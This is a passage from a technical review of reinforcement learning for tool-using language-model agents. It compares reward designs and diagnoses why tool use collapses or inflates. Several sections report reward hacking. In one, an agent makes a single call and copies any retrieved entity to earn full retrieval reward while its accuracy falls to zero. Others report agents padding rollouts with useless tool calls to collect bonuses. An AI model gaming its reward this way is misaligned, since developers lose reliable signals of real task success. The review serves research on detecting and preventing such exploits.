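The step reward had four equal parts: the outcome, valid syntax, a query that used a link on the correct path, and agreement between the agent's reasoning and its next call. Accuracy rose to 32.5%, but the agent made exactly one call per question, always to the command that lists outgoing links. That command never returns an empty list, but the list contains no entities that could be an answer. Only one correct answer in the test contained an entity from the tool.

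To check whether the calls helped in some less visible way, Sun and Kazakov sampled 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, with and without tools. Tool access lowered pass@16 by 0.4 percentage points, effectively no change. For the models trained on command variety, tool access raised pass@16 by 14.2 points under the original KL penalty and 11.4 under the stronger one. The correlation between the step reward and correct answers stayed between 0.95 and 0.97 throughout training, so a developer who checked only that correlation would have missed the problem.

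The variety reward gave half its points for using more of the four commands, a quarter for the share of calls that returned something, and a quarter for the outcome. It produced real tool use by step 100, but by step 150 the agent was writing its search tags inside its reasoning, and by step 200 the software could no longer read the calls. A stronger KL penalty, not the reward, kept the format intact beyond step 400, but a sweep over five penalty strengths showed no steady trend.

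### The retrieval reward and its loophole

The retrieval reward kept the points for variety and the outcome, and based the remaining quarter on the fraction of calls that returned an entity found in the final answer, which can be computed without an answer key. The correct-via-tool rate rose for 250 steps with no increase in calls, which suggests that the queries had become more precise. Even at the peak, only 338 of the 1,392 correct answers contained a retrieved entity, so about three quarters may have come from the agent's memory.

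Sun and Kazakov suggest that the agent learned to get the full retrieval score by making one call, copying any entity from the result and stopping. A multi-step search scores lower because it needs calls that list links, and these return no entities. Between training steps 250 and 300, calls fell from three per question to one, and the outcome part of the reward fell from 0.41 to 0.0007. Total reward was highest at step 300, when accuracy was zero.

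This explains the drop to one call but not everything else. The variety reward had twice the weight of the retrieval reward and should have favoured more calls. Both rewards had also fallen to about 0.09 by step 400, so the agent did not settle into an exploit that earned high reward.

The paper's broader explanation is that the interface gave the agent too little feedback. At least 99% of the agent's faulty calls returned the same empty list, which does not show whether the entity, the link or both were wrong. A Python error message, by contrast, identifies the line that failed. If the lack of feedback caused the collapse, informative messages should prevent it.

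Sun and Kazakov tested this in smaller runs, evaluated on 200 questions. In two runs with the retrieval reward, they replaced the empty list with a message that distinguished a missing entity from an unavailable link. Both runs still collapsed, reaching zero accuracy and about one call per question by step 150. The messages may have given the agent more text to copy. In three other runs, they kept the empty lists and gave retrieval points only if the agent had made at least two different calls that returned something. None of these runs had collapsed when they ended, at steps 300, 350 and 400, and the agent kept making three calls per question.

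Closing the loophole therefore mattered more than explaining the errors. Error messages may still help in other ways. Under the variety reward, accuracy was 37.0% and 36.5% in two runs with messages and 34.0% without them, but that is a difference of only five or six answers out of 200.

For the last row of the table, Sun and Kazakov took the model trained with the stronger KL penalty, kept 14,082 rollouts in which it had answered correctly and used the tool productively, and trained a fresh copy to imitate them before returning to the variety reward. Four runs averaged 40.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Another run, which continued from the same trained model without the imitation step, reached 39.4% accuracy and a correct-via-tool rate of 4.59%. Training with the retrieval reward had reached twice that rate before it failed, so the model did learn something useful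 from that reward for a while.

### Dense, sparse and staged rewards in travel planning

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* that outcome rewards can work for agents, though the knowledge-graph results might suggest otherwise. They used TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which the agent looks up flights, accommodation and other details with six tools, then writes an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it obeys every commonsense rule, such as using only facts from the database, and meets every user requirement, such as the budget.

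They compared four rewards:

- The dense reward adds the share of rules satisfied, a point for satisfying every rule of each kind, and a point for complete success.
- The semi-sparse reward drops the partial shares and keeps the all-or-nothing points.
- The sparse reward is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise.
- The staged reward starts as the dense one and changes to the sparse one during training.

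All four used the same 1,000 training tasks and the same settings at each model size. The table gives success on 1,000 unseen travel tasks and average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions for which the agent's only tool was Wikipedia search.

| Model and test | Warm-up only | Dense | Semi-sparse | Sparse | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, travel | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
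| 3 billion, travel | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion, travel | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |
| 1.5 billion, factual questions | 11.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| 3 billion, factual questions | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion, factual questions | 41.9% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from staging, that the larger model does best with the dense reward, and that outcome-only feedback is insufficient for long tasks. The claim about outcome-only feedback is too strong for these results. This sparse reward came within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best result at the three model sizes, and beat the semi-sparse reward at two of them. A score near 50% on 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and scores would vary further across repeated training runs. The claim that the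 best reward depends on model size is plausible, but it is also based on small differences in score.

The warm-up helps explain why the sparse reward worked. Imitating 1,198 successful transcripts from a larger model, with about nine tool calls each, brought the models' success rates to between 7% and 20%. If each model succeeded at its average rate on every task, about 44%, 65% and 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures at the three model sizes. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the true shares were probably lower, but they were far above those in the knowledge-graph runs.

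The choice of tasks had a much larger effect than the choice of reward. With the 3-billion-parameter model and the staged reward, training only on hard tasks gave 25.9% success, compared with 49.9% for a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks. The largest gap between two rewards at any model size was 5.8 points. For the smallest model, how rollouts were selected also mattered more than the reward. When Wu and colleagues switched from GRPO to DAPO, a variant that discards groups whose rewards are all equal, that model's success under the semi-sparse reward rose from 30.1% to 36.9%.

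On factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.2 points lower after training with the dense reward than after the warm-up alone, and its score fell on all seven sets. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reward's density, which they say makes the model overfit to travel planning. Density can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse reward also lowered the same model's score by 3.2 points. At 1.5 billion parameters, the staged reward was the best for travel planning and by far the worst for factual questions. The semi-sparse reward gave the most consistently good results on factual questions, ranking first at two model sizes and second at the third.

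### Rewards that depend on the number of calls

None of the travel rewards directly counted tool calls. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ASTRA* that rewards that do so can fail in opposite directions. They used tasks that break into sub-questions with known answers. If an agent solves s of a task's n sub-questions in c calls, recall is s ÷ n, the share of sub-questions solved, and precision is s ÷ c, the number solved per call. The paper's F1 reward is the harmonic mean of the two, or 2s ÷ (n + c).

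| Behaviour on a task with four sub-questions | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all four in four calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solves all four in twelve calls | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Solves one in one call and stops | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The formulas also show when another call is worth making. If the reward is recall alone, another call is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of solving something. If the reward is precision alone, the call must have a better chance of success than the agent's average so far, so an agent whose first call succeeded has no reason to make a second. With F1, the call is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds half the current score. This threshold is never above 50%, and it is low early in a task, when the agent has solved little.

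The training results matched this arithmetic. When only the reward varied, rewarding recall alone made the number of turns grow rapidly until training collapsed. Rewarding precision alone made the number of turns drop sharply, and that run collapsed later. Rewarding F1 kept both the number of turns and the training stable.

The available tools also affected how well the F1 reward worked. Tian and colleagues normally added irrelevant tools to each task, some of them similar to the right ones. Of the three mixtures they tried, the one with only the required tools led to the worst performance. It gave the agent little opportunity to learn to reject wrong tools.

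Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, measured the recall problem in an agent that answers chemistry questions by calling property calculators and databases. The questions need 3.15 calls on average. One reward was based on how many of the reference calls the agent had made with the right tool and arguments, with no penalty for extra calls. After 100 training steps without a warm-up, the agent found 98% of the right tools by making 18.33 calls per question. About half of these calls repeated a tool it had already used, and 97% of rollouts ran out of budget before giving an answer.

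Under three rewards that included precision, the agent made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and ended every rollout with an answer. This agent's tools return explicit error messages when a call has the wrong form, and in a training rollout the agent read one and corrected an argument name. Informative errors did not protect the agent from a reward with a loophole, which is consistent with the knowledge-graph test.

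Developers can also discourage tool use by accident. *S1-VL* (ScienceOne AI, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that can write code to crop or enlarge images. The first reward weighted correctness at 0.5, consistency at 0.3 and efficient tool use at 0.2. The efficiency term gave full marks for zero or one tool call and lower marks for more. Under this reward, the model stopped using the tool entirely.

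A correct answer could earn the full 1.0 without a tool call. If the model made a call, half the consistency score depended on whether the last cropped image contained enough information to answer the question. If it did not, the same correct answer earned 0.85, so making a call risked a lower score and brought no direct reward.

The revised reward gives zero efficiency points for making no calls, adds a bonus of 0.1 for making at least one, and lowers the weight on efficiency to 0.1. A correct answer now earns at most 0.8 without a call and 1.0 with one useful call. ScienceOne AI reports that this ended the collapse. But the revision changed two terms at once, both in favour of calling the tool, so we can't tell from the comparison whether either change alone would have been enough. The supporting curves plot the rewards, which are hard to compare because the original and revised formulas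 measure different things.

The new formula is also biased, because it favours unnecessary crops. On a question that needs no crop, a correct answer earns 0.85 with one crop and 0.8 without, although the developers wanted the model to use the tool only when it helps.

### Bonuses that require a correct answer

A natural safeguard is to give the bonus only when the final answer is right. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared the bonus with and without this condition. Its agent answers questions about long videos and can request frames from a chosen interval or convert a time into a frame number.

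He and colleagues first tried a reward for correct formatting, about as large as the reward for a correct answer. The agent quickly reduced its use of both actions. Answering at once, even with a guess, was a safe way to earn the format points, whereas a badly written action could forfeit the entire reward. They dropped the format reward and relied instead on ending the rollout after an invalid action.

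Next, He and colleagues gave the agent a bonus of 0.2 for looking up a frame number, whether or not its answer was correct. Its reasoning degenerated into repeated phrases, and in one example it looked up the same moment three times before guessing. The researchers explain that the bonus was easier to earn than a correct answer. That accounts for the first lookup, but the bonus was the same for one lookup or several, so it had also caused repetition that it didn't reward.

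Requiring a correct answer prevented this collapse, but the agent still took actions that made no sense and happened to precede a right answer. When asked about a moment 34 seconds into a video, it found that the moment was at frame 815 but requested frames 565 to 645 instead. To stop this, He and colleagues added automatic checks for repeated actions, unused lookups and mismatches between reasoning and action, and gave no reward to any rollout that failed a check. In their smaller experiments, the checks also improved accuracy.

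The same condition, that only correct answers earn the bonus, did not prevent collapse when the bonus was for taking more turns. This bonus was 0.2 per turn before the answer, up to 0.6. Without the condition, the average number of turns rose above three and then collapsed around step 270. With it, the collapse came earlier, around step 170.

GRPO's normalisation may be one reason the condition offers limited protection. Suppose all eight rollouts answer correctly, and two of them also earn a bonus of 0.2. The rewards are two 1.2s and six 1.0s, so the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if only those two had been correct. The condition stops a small bonus from dominating groups in which every answer is wrong, but the bonus can still dominate when every answer is right. On questions the agent already finds easy, training would mainly reward extra turns.

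This pressure should disappear once every rollout has earned the maximum bonus, so it doesn't explain why the agent's text then became meaningless. He and colleagues blame the general instability of training over many turns, which the bonus made worse.

### The case for fine-grained rewards

These failures do not show that detailed rewards are a mistake, and *ToolRL: Reward Is All Tool Learning Needs* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) argues in favor of such rewards. Dariani and colleagues describe its reward as giving separate credit for tool names, parameter names and parameter values, instead of checking only the answer. A call with the right tool and one wrong value then scores higher than a call to the wrong tool, while an outcome reward might treat the two alike.

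Results from the chemistry agent support part of this argument. Training with a similar reward that includes precision, without a warm-up, raised the F1 score for choosing tools from 85.6% to 92.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. A warm-up alone reached 93.5%, and the two stages together reached 95.8%. No run used only an outcome reward, so the results don't show how much the reward's finer detail contributed.

Better calls also did not always lead to better answers. The reward depended on how the agent's calls compared with a reference sequence, not on its answer. When Dariani and colleagues added reinforcement learning after the warm-up, the share of answers that another model judged correct rose from 65.5% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 69.5% to 64.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, even though the Llama model's calls became more accurate. With 200 test questions, both changes could be partly noise, but they are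 still a reason not to treat a score for tool calls as a measure of success.

Adding the answer to the reward did not help, because the program required each value that the tools had returned to appear in the answer digit for digit. Only 57% of numerical values passed, although the agent had reported 92% of them to within 1%. This version of the reward was the least stable of the three that included precision. A looser comparison of numbers might have given a different result.

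Newer methods assign detailed credit without needing a list of desired behaviours. The self-distilled shaping of Zhang and colleagues scores tokens against written advice. It gives no bonus for the number of tool calls, so padding a rollout with extra calls brings no obvious gain. The staged reward in TravelPlanner is a simpler alternative that withdraws partial credit once the agent has had time to learn the basics, but it was best for travel at only two of the three model sizes.

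### What recurs and what remains in dispute

In the clearest cases of exploitation, a developer could have found the problem before training by calculating the reward for a few simple behaviours, such as making no tool calls, making one and copying its output, or making as many as possible. This test reveals the flaws in the chemistry agent's recall reward, the first efficiency score for images and the retrieval reward on the knowledge graph. It also explains why requiring two productive calls removed the early collapse in the knowledge graph case.

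Sun and Kazakov applied their final recipe, a warm-up on successful rollouts followed by the variety reward, to Llama-3.1-8B. Within 50 steps, the share of rollouts with a tool call fell from 44.4% to 0.1%, although three quarters of the reward's weight was on tool use. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 32.7% over the same period. With the same recipe, Qwen2.5-7B kept making three tool calls per question. A reward that keeps one model using its tools may therefore fail with another, for reasons this experiment does not identify.

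Results on the KL penalty also conflict. On the knowledge graph, a stronger penalty preserved the call format for hundreds of steps. Wu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and He and colleagues all removed the penalty, yet in each case training remained stable under some rewards. Their agents may have needed the penalty less because they started from better warm-ups or used more familiar formats, but none of these comparisons varied the penalty and the warm-up together.

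Results differ most sharply on whether an outcome reward is enough, and the difference may depend largely on how well the agent performs at the start. An outcome reward failed completely for an agent that began with almost no exact matches, but came close to the best alternative for agents that already completed 7% to 20% of their tasks. A direct test would give the same agent several warm-ups of different quality and compare outcome rewards with detailed rewards after each.

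## Measurements of tool use during training

Developers can record how often an agent calls its tools at each training step. In some runs the count falls almost to zero, and in others it rises until every rollout contains a call. Accuracy can improve in both cases, so the count is hard to interpret unless researchers also measure how well the agent could perform without the tool or with more calls to it.

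### A visual agent that stopped zooming in

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim describe an agent that stopped using its tool while its answers to questions about images improved. They started with Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to zoom in on a chosen part of an image, and trained it further on about 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional layout of scenes in photographs, such as which of two things a man is facing. Zooming in helps with only some of these questions.

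Accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test of 5,250 multiple-choice questions, rose from 54.5% to 59.2%, while the share of rollouts in which the model zoomed in fell from about 20% to almost none. Tool use declined in the same way on a second training set of 6,000 questions, where it began at around 40%.

A rollout that zooms in takes more turns and may reach the turn limit before it answers, which could discourage tool use. Kim, Tan and Kim excluded rollouts that exceeded the limit from the update, so the agent was not penalized for them. They also used a version of the training objective that reduces GRPO's preference for short outputs, but tool use still collapsed.

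They then varied the reward and the agent's access to the tool:

| Training | Rollouts using the tool at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome reward | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy bonus | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy bonus for the first 60 steps only | not reported | 62.5% |
| Tool banned, with entropy bonus | 0% | 57.8% |

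The tool bonus in the table comes from an earlier agent called DeepEyes. Let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let U be 1 if the rollout used the tool at least once and 0 otherwise. The reward is

C + λ × C × U

where λ sets the size of the bonus. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a second call earns no more than the first.

The other formula, from an agent called PixelReasoner, pays more when the agent rarely uses the tool on that question:

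C + α × max(H − r, 0) × U + β × min(N − n, 0)

Here r is the share of the question's rollouts that use the tool, H is a target for that share, n is the number of calls in the rollout, and N is the number allowed. The first added term rewards tool use while r is below H, even if the answer is wrong. The second penalizes rollouts that make more than N calls.

This second formula should stop encouraging tool use once r reaches H, yet it pushed usage close to 100% within 20 steps. One possible reason is that it rewards tool use whenever a group happens to fall below the target, but doesn't discourage rollouts with a few calls when a group is above it. Like the simpler bonus, it improved accuracy only slightly.

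Kim, Tan and Kim found that the agent with the tool bonus zoomed in about three times as often as the ordinary agent, but the regions it chose were no more varied. They sampled 50 rollouts per question at step 40 and measured how much the zoomed regions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.557 with the tool bonus, 0.554 for the ordinary agent and 0.494 with the entropy bonus. The entropy bonus switched on only when entropy fell below a target, because a fixed bonus had either done nothing or produced garbled text.

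### Did the tool serve as temporary support?

Kim, Tan and Kim conclude that the tool acted as scaffolding. They argue that zooming in early in training exposed the agent to evidence that improved its reasoning, and that the improvement remained after the agent stopped using the tool. They base this partly on the 1.1-point gap between the ordinary agent and the one that never had the tool.

The 1.1-point gap is weak evidence. The researchers averaged eight answers per question, which reduces the noise from sampling answers, but all eight came from one trained model. They report no variation across training seeds. In Sun and Kazakov's knowledge-graph experiments, four repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If these runs varied as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and a gap of 1.1 would not be unusual. The 0.7-point gain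 from the tool bonus is even weaker evidence. A language model matched the agent's answers to the multiple-choice options, and it disagreed with a human on about 6% of the 128 answers checked from the agent with the bonus.

The ban may also have hurt the agent for a reason unrelated to scaffolding, since Mini-o3 had already learned to rely on zooming. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues showed two models a description of a zoom tool but prevented them from running it. Before any further training, the models' accuracy was 5.8 and 13.0 points lower than when the prompt did not mention the tool. An agent trained under a ban can adapt to it, but may use some of its training to do so.

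The results with the entropy bonus support the scaffolding claim better. The bonus raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the agent could zoom in and lowered it by 0.3 when it could not. The two entropy runs differ by 5.1 points, more than seed noise of the size above would explain. The ordinary agent's 59.2% is its score after accuracy levelled off, while the entropy runs' scores are their peaks, so the 3.7 points may slightly overstate the gain. The run with the bonus for only 60 steps suggests that most of the benefit came early.

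By contrast, Ma and colleagues found no lasting benefit from access to a tool. They trained each of two models with and without a zoom tool, then tested all four versions without it. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it. For Qwen3-VL, the scores were 68.1% and 67.8%. These experiments used other image tasks and no entropy bonus, so they do not refute the claim about spatial reasoning, but they weaken the case that scaffolding is a general effect of tools.

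Researchers could separate the two parts of the claim with a further control that lets the agent zoom in during training but returns an irrelevant part of the image. If the entropy bonus still helped, varied behaviour would be enough to explain the benefit; otherwise, the agent must have learned from what it saw.

### When code only checks an answer

An agent can also keep calling its tool but stop relying on it. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solve competition mathematics problems and can run Python code. They use the term interaction collapse for when an agent reasons at length in text, then runs a short program to check an answer it has already reached. The share of rollouts with a tool call can stay high even when each rollout contains few calls.

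They gave the same 4-billion-parameter model five different starts before reinforcement learning:

| Start | Tool use during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No warm-up | Stayed minimal |
| No warm-up, with reward only for a correct answer that used the tool | Rose, then often fell back to shallow checks |
| Text solutions with the calculations rewritten as code | Rose, then fell to a low level |
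| Solutions written by a coding model | Reached about four calls |
| 45,000 solutions, many with long series of calls | Stayed high |

Most examples in the third and fourth warm-ups contained only one or two tool calls, so imitating them taught the model how to call the tool but also to call it rarely. Neither warm-up led to higher accuracy than starting without a warm-up.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted their own examples by number of tool calls, trained on each subset separately and compared accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The 4,000 examples with at least nine calls gave the best result, followed by the full 45,000, the 37,000 with at most five calls and the 22,000 with at most one. The best set was also the smallest, so its advantage can't come from size. Training on it also kept entropy higher throughout. But problems that take nine calls may be harder than problems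 that take one, and the researchers compared the difficulty only of their full set and one of the other warm-ups.

Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 72.7% before the warm-up to 54.6% straight after it. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 85.0%, and increasing the length limit for each attempt brought it to 90.0%.

The number of calls also fell early in this successful run. It rose again when Zhang and colleagues increased the limit on each rollout from about 18,000 to 32,000 tokens, and accuracy kept improving. The model was probably making fewer redundant calls during the early fall, but someone looking only at call counts could not have distinguished this from the start of a collapse.

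### Paying for every call in a correct answer

*PyVision-RL* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a reward instead of a special warm-up to keep an agent calling its tool. The agent writes Python code to crop, measure or redraw an image. A correct answer earns 1 plus 0.1 for each call in the rollout, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The average number of calls kept rising with the per-call bonus, but fell quickly and settled at a low value without it.

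The effect on accuracy took longer to appear. Averaged over the seven reported tests, the agent with the bonus was 0.6 points behind the agent without it at step 300, 1.0 behind at step 400, and 0.6 ahead at step 500. At step 500 it led on all three tests of finding small details in images, by 1.0 to 1.9 points, and each agent led on two of the four mathematics tests. The paper gives no later result without the bonus, so the case for a lasting advantage depends on one checkpoint.

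The bonus also penalises correct answers reached with fewer calls. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, six with three calls and two with one, the rewards are 1.3 and 1.1 and the mean is 1.25. The two one-call rollouts get an advantage of −0.15, so training discourages them. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this effect is the main reason the number of calls rose. They reduced the effect by training on the groups with the widest spread of rewards, which usually contain both wrong and correct answers.

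They also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, which would have turned those small differences into large advantages. This may be why their agent trained stably for 700 steps, while He and colleagues' video agent, which had a similar bonus for extra turns in correct rollouts, collapsed around step 170. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Many of the added calls did little. A large share of the agent's programs only displayed the original image again. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent was revisiting the image, which might help it, but each such call earned the same 0.1 reward as a crop that revealed a hidden detail. When rewarded for tool use, another image agent, described in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, often gave its answer before using the tool, so those calls could not have contributed to the answer.

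### Searching when there is no need

By contrast, Jin and colleagues' search agent, *Search-R1*, searched on every question when Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the published 7-billion-parameter model in *AdaSearch*. When asked to answer from memory, the model got 27.6% of the questions right, so searching was unnecessary for more than a quarter of them. Searching still raised overall accuracy to 39.4%.

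The outcome reward did not discourage those searches. An agent that can search without penalty and usually benefits from it has little reason to learn when it could answer without searching. Lin and colleagues measured this skill with an F1 score, which is zero for an agent that always searches and high only for one that skips the search on most of the questions it can answer alone and on few of the others.

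A penalty for each search made the agent skip too many searches. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with a reward for correct answers that fell by 0.05 for each search. It correctly answered only 36.1% of the questions on which it chose not to search, and its overall accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 38.1% for the same model trained without the penalty.

AdaSearch instead trains the model separately to decide whether to search. It first trains the model to answer both with and without search. It then labels each training question by whether the model usually succeeds from memory, and rewards the model for predicting that label. This cut searches by 34% to 38% on two models, while accuracy fell by 2.1 and 1.7 points. The F1 scores for the decision were 54.0% and 60.6%, so the agents still misjudged many questions.

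An agent can also learn to call a tool because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it is not. In one run, they put a label resembling a web index entry in front of every factual question. When they then added the label to simple mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, the agent searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the extra searches.

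Attaching programming-related labels to the mathematics problems in training did not produce a similar habit with the Python tool. The agent's accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75% in training, while its accuracy on mathematics had barely changed. Yang and colleagues infer that an agent must learn to use a tool well before a cue can trigger its use. The cue's meaning also matters, since programming labels attached to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. With another cue, the habit appeared when at least 80% of the training examples followed the pattern, but not at 70%. Each condition used only one training seed, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

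The researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call that a language model judged unnecessary. Needless searches on mathematics problems fell almost to zero without a general loss of accuracy. But they report results for this reward only on mathematics, where search is never needed, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would score just as well.

### What decides the direction

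The simplest influence on tool use is how useful the tool is. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents with search engines of different quality. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped searching. With BM25, which matches keywords, it searched more and more, apparently to make up for poor results. With E5, a stronger engine that compares meanings, it settled at a moderate number of searches. An agent can therefore call a mediocre tool more often than a good one. In *Learning to Use Tools*, where code helped directly with an arithmetic puzzle, an outcome reward was enough to increase its use.

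During training, however, the tool's value depends on how much it helps the agent at its current level of skill. An agent may abandon a tool it could have learned to use well if, as in the earlier illustration, its clumsy early use of the tool does worse than answering directly. The starting policy therefore matters. The long warm-up examples in *ASTER* gave the agent enough practice to benefit from many calls before reinforcement learning began to select among its habits.

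Long rollouts have a cost even when the reward does not mention length, because they may never reach an answer. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) gives a striking example from a system in which several agents share the work of answering questions. Its developers trained the searching agent with an outcome reward and tested it on the same 1,000 questions every 100 steps:

| Step | Ended without any search | Gave a final answer | Correct |
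|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

At step 300, half the attempts ended without an answer. If those count as wrong, the system was right in about 52% of the attempts it finished, compared with 22% at step 400. On average, the reward still favoured searching at step 300. But if the share of finished attempts had kept falling, searching would soon have received less reward than answering at once. The paper does not isolate the cause, and training instability may also have contributed.

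Rewards can overcome these pressures, but they tend to move the agent to an extreme. Bonuses for tool use raised the spatial-reasoning agent's tool use from 20% to 100%, and penalties for searching made agents search too little. Ma and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they added a reward of 0.1 for correct answers that used the zoom tool. Qwen2.5-VL used the tool to correct more of its errors, but it also got more answers wrong that it would have got right without the tool. The bonus hardly affected Qwen3-VL, which had already learned to use the tool in its original training.

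### When giving up a tool is a fault

It is reasonable for an agent to stop using a tool if it would have done about as well without it, allowing for the time and money spent on calls, but not if the tool would have corrected errors that the agent continues to make. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) interprets shorter responses as a drop in unnecessary tool use, because many of its images were simple and accuracy rose from about 0.60 to 0.70. That may well be right, but rising accuracy is not enough to establish it, since accuracy also rose in runs where the agent was ignoring a tool that could have helped.

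A better test runs each checkpoint on the same questions with and without the tool, as Ma and colleagues did. For example, a hypothetical model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. With the tool, it corrects 8 of its 40 errors but changes 5 of its 60 correct answers to wrong ones, for a total of 63. If it later makes fewer calls because it can answer more questions alone or avoids the calls that did damage, it has become more efficient, but it has a fault if its errors remain and it stops making the calls that corrected them.

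Ma and colleagues found that at least 70% of the change in accuracy during training also appeared when they removed the tool, so the tool had fewer errors left to correct. Tool calls also turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones as training went on. But on three of the tests, there were 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool before training and still failed afterwards, with or without it. The model did not call the tool on 271 of these. The researchers inspected 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have zoomed in for 82 of them.

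Calling the tool would not necessarily have corrected those answers. The model called the tool and still answered wrongly on 99 questions. In 52 of them it zoomed in on the wrong place, and in another 37 it had the right part of the image in view.

The paired test is limited because it measures only how much a tool helps the agent at its current level of skill, so an agent that never learned to use a tool can appear sensible for avoiding it. To find out how much the tool could help, researchers also need to supply the result of a skilled call, such as the correct part of the image, or train a comparison agent that keeps practising. Judged by the second method, interaction collapse in *ASTER* was a fault, because the same model became much more accurate when it kept using code. For the spatial-reasoning agent, using the tool in every rollout added only 0.7 points, so giving it up late in training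 looks more like efficiency. The agent trailed the entropy runs by more than that because it had explored too little beforehand.

Whether a habit of using few calls helps an agent also depends on how many calls it is allowed after training. Zhang and colleagues trained one agent with a limit of 10 calls per problem and another with a limit of 50. When they allowed 256 calls in testing, the agent trained with the higher limit did better, scoring 83.0% to the other's 77.7%. When they allowed only two, it scored 32.3% and the other scored 51.5%.

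Some developers now build such comparisons into training. *ToolVision* (2026) runs the model on each question with and without tools, and gives extra reward for successful tool use mainly on questions the model rarely answers correctly without them. *AdaVDR* (2026), which trains an agent to research questions about videos, skips individual calls to test whether they were necessary. A call counts as necessary if it found useful information that the model could not recover without it. Giving more weight to necessary information in training raised the share of necessary calls from 54.6% to 76.2% on one test and from 53.2% to 74.5% on another.

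## Diagnoses of training runs that broke down

Counts of tool calls show when an agent's behaviour changed, but not which updates changed it. To identify those updates, several groups of researchers have tracked the probabilities of individual tokens, the credit each token receives and the gradient in failing runs. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that a batch of rollouts produces in the model's weights. When its size, or norm, jumps, a single update can undo much of what the model has learned.

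### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on three simple games: choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs (Bandit), pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban), and crossing a slippery grid where a move could go wrong (Frozen Lake). They also trained a 3-billion-parameter version to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online store. Rewards there were high from the start, and training succeeded with both PPO and GRPO. On Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved and then collapsed.

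By then the agent had fallen into the Echo Trap described earlier, repeating a fixed template of reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that training had reinforced shortcuts that earned reward early on too strongly, and that the agent then learned from more and more copies of its own text. Its reasoning also got shorter, with the average length on Sokoban falling from 307 to 90 tokens over 200 steps.

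The clearest warning was a fall in the spread of rewards among rollouts of the same prompt. With PPO on Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, but the average reward kept rising until step 120, and the gradient began to spike at step 170. On Frozen Lake, the spread fell 50 steps before the reward did. On Sokoban, the spread gave no warning because it fell at the same time as the reward, near step 10.

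A falling spread in rewards can also be a sign of success. If rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is 0.5 when half the rollouts succeed and about 0.22 when 95% do. The drop on Frozen Lake came when performance was close to its best, so it may partly have reflected mastery. A falling spread is most worrying when the success rate does not rise.

Entropy was a less consistent signal. Wang and colleagues list falling entropy as a sign of the Echo Trap, but in their GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban, entropy rose rapidly or swung erratically during the collapse.

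Their main remedy is to rank prompts by how much their rewards vary and train only on those that vary most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the rollouts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. The filter helped GRPO only modestly. The complete method also removed the KL penalty and allowed larger increases in token probabilities, so its overall gains don't come from the filter alone.

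### Void turns and exploding gradients

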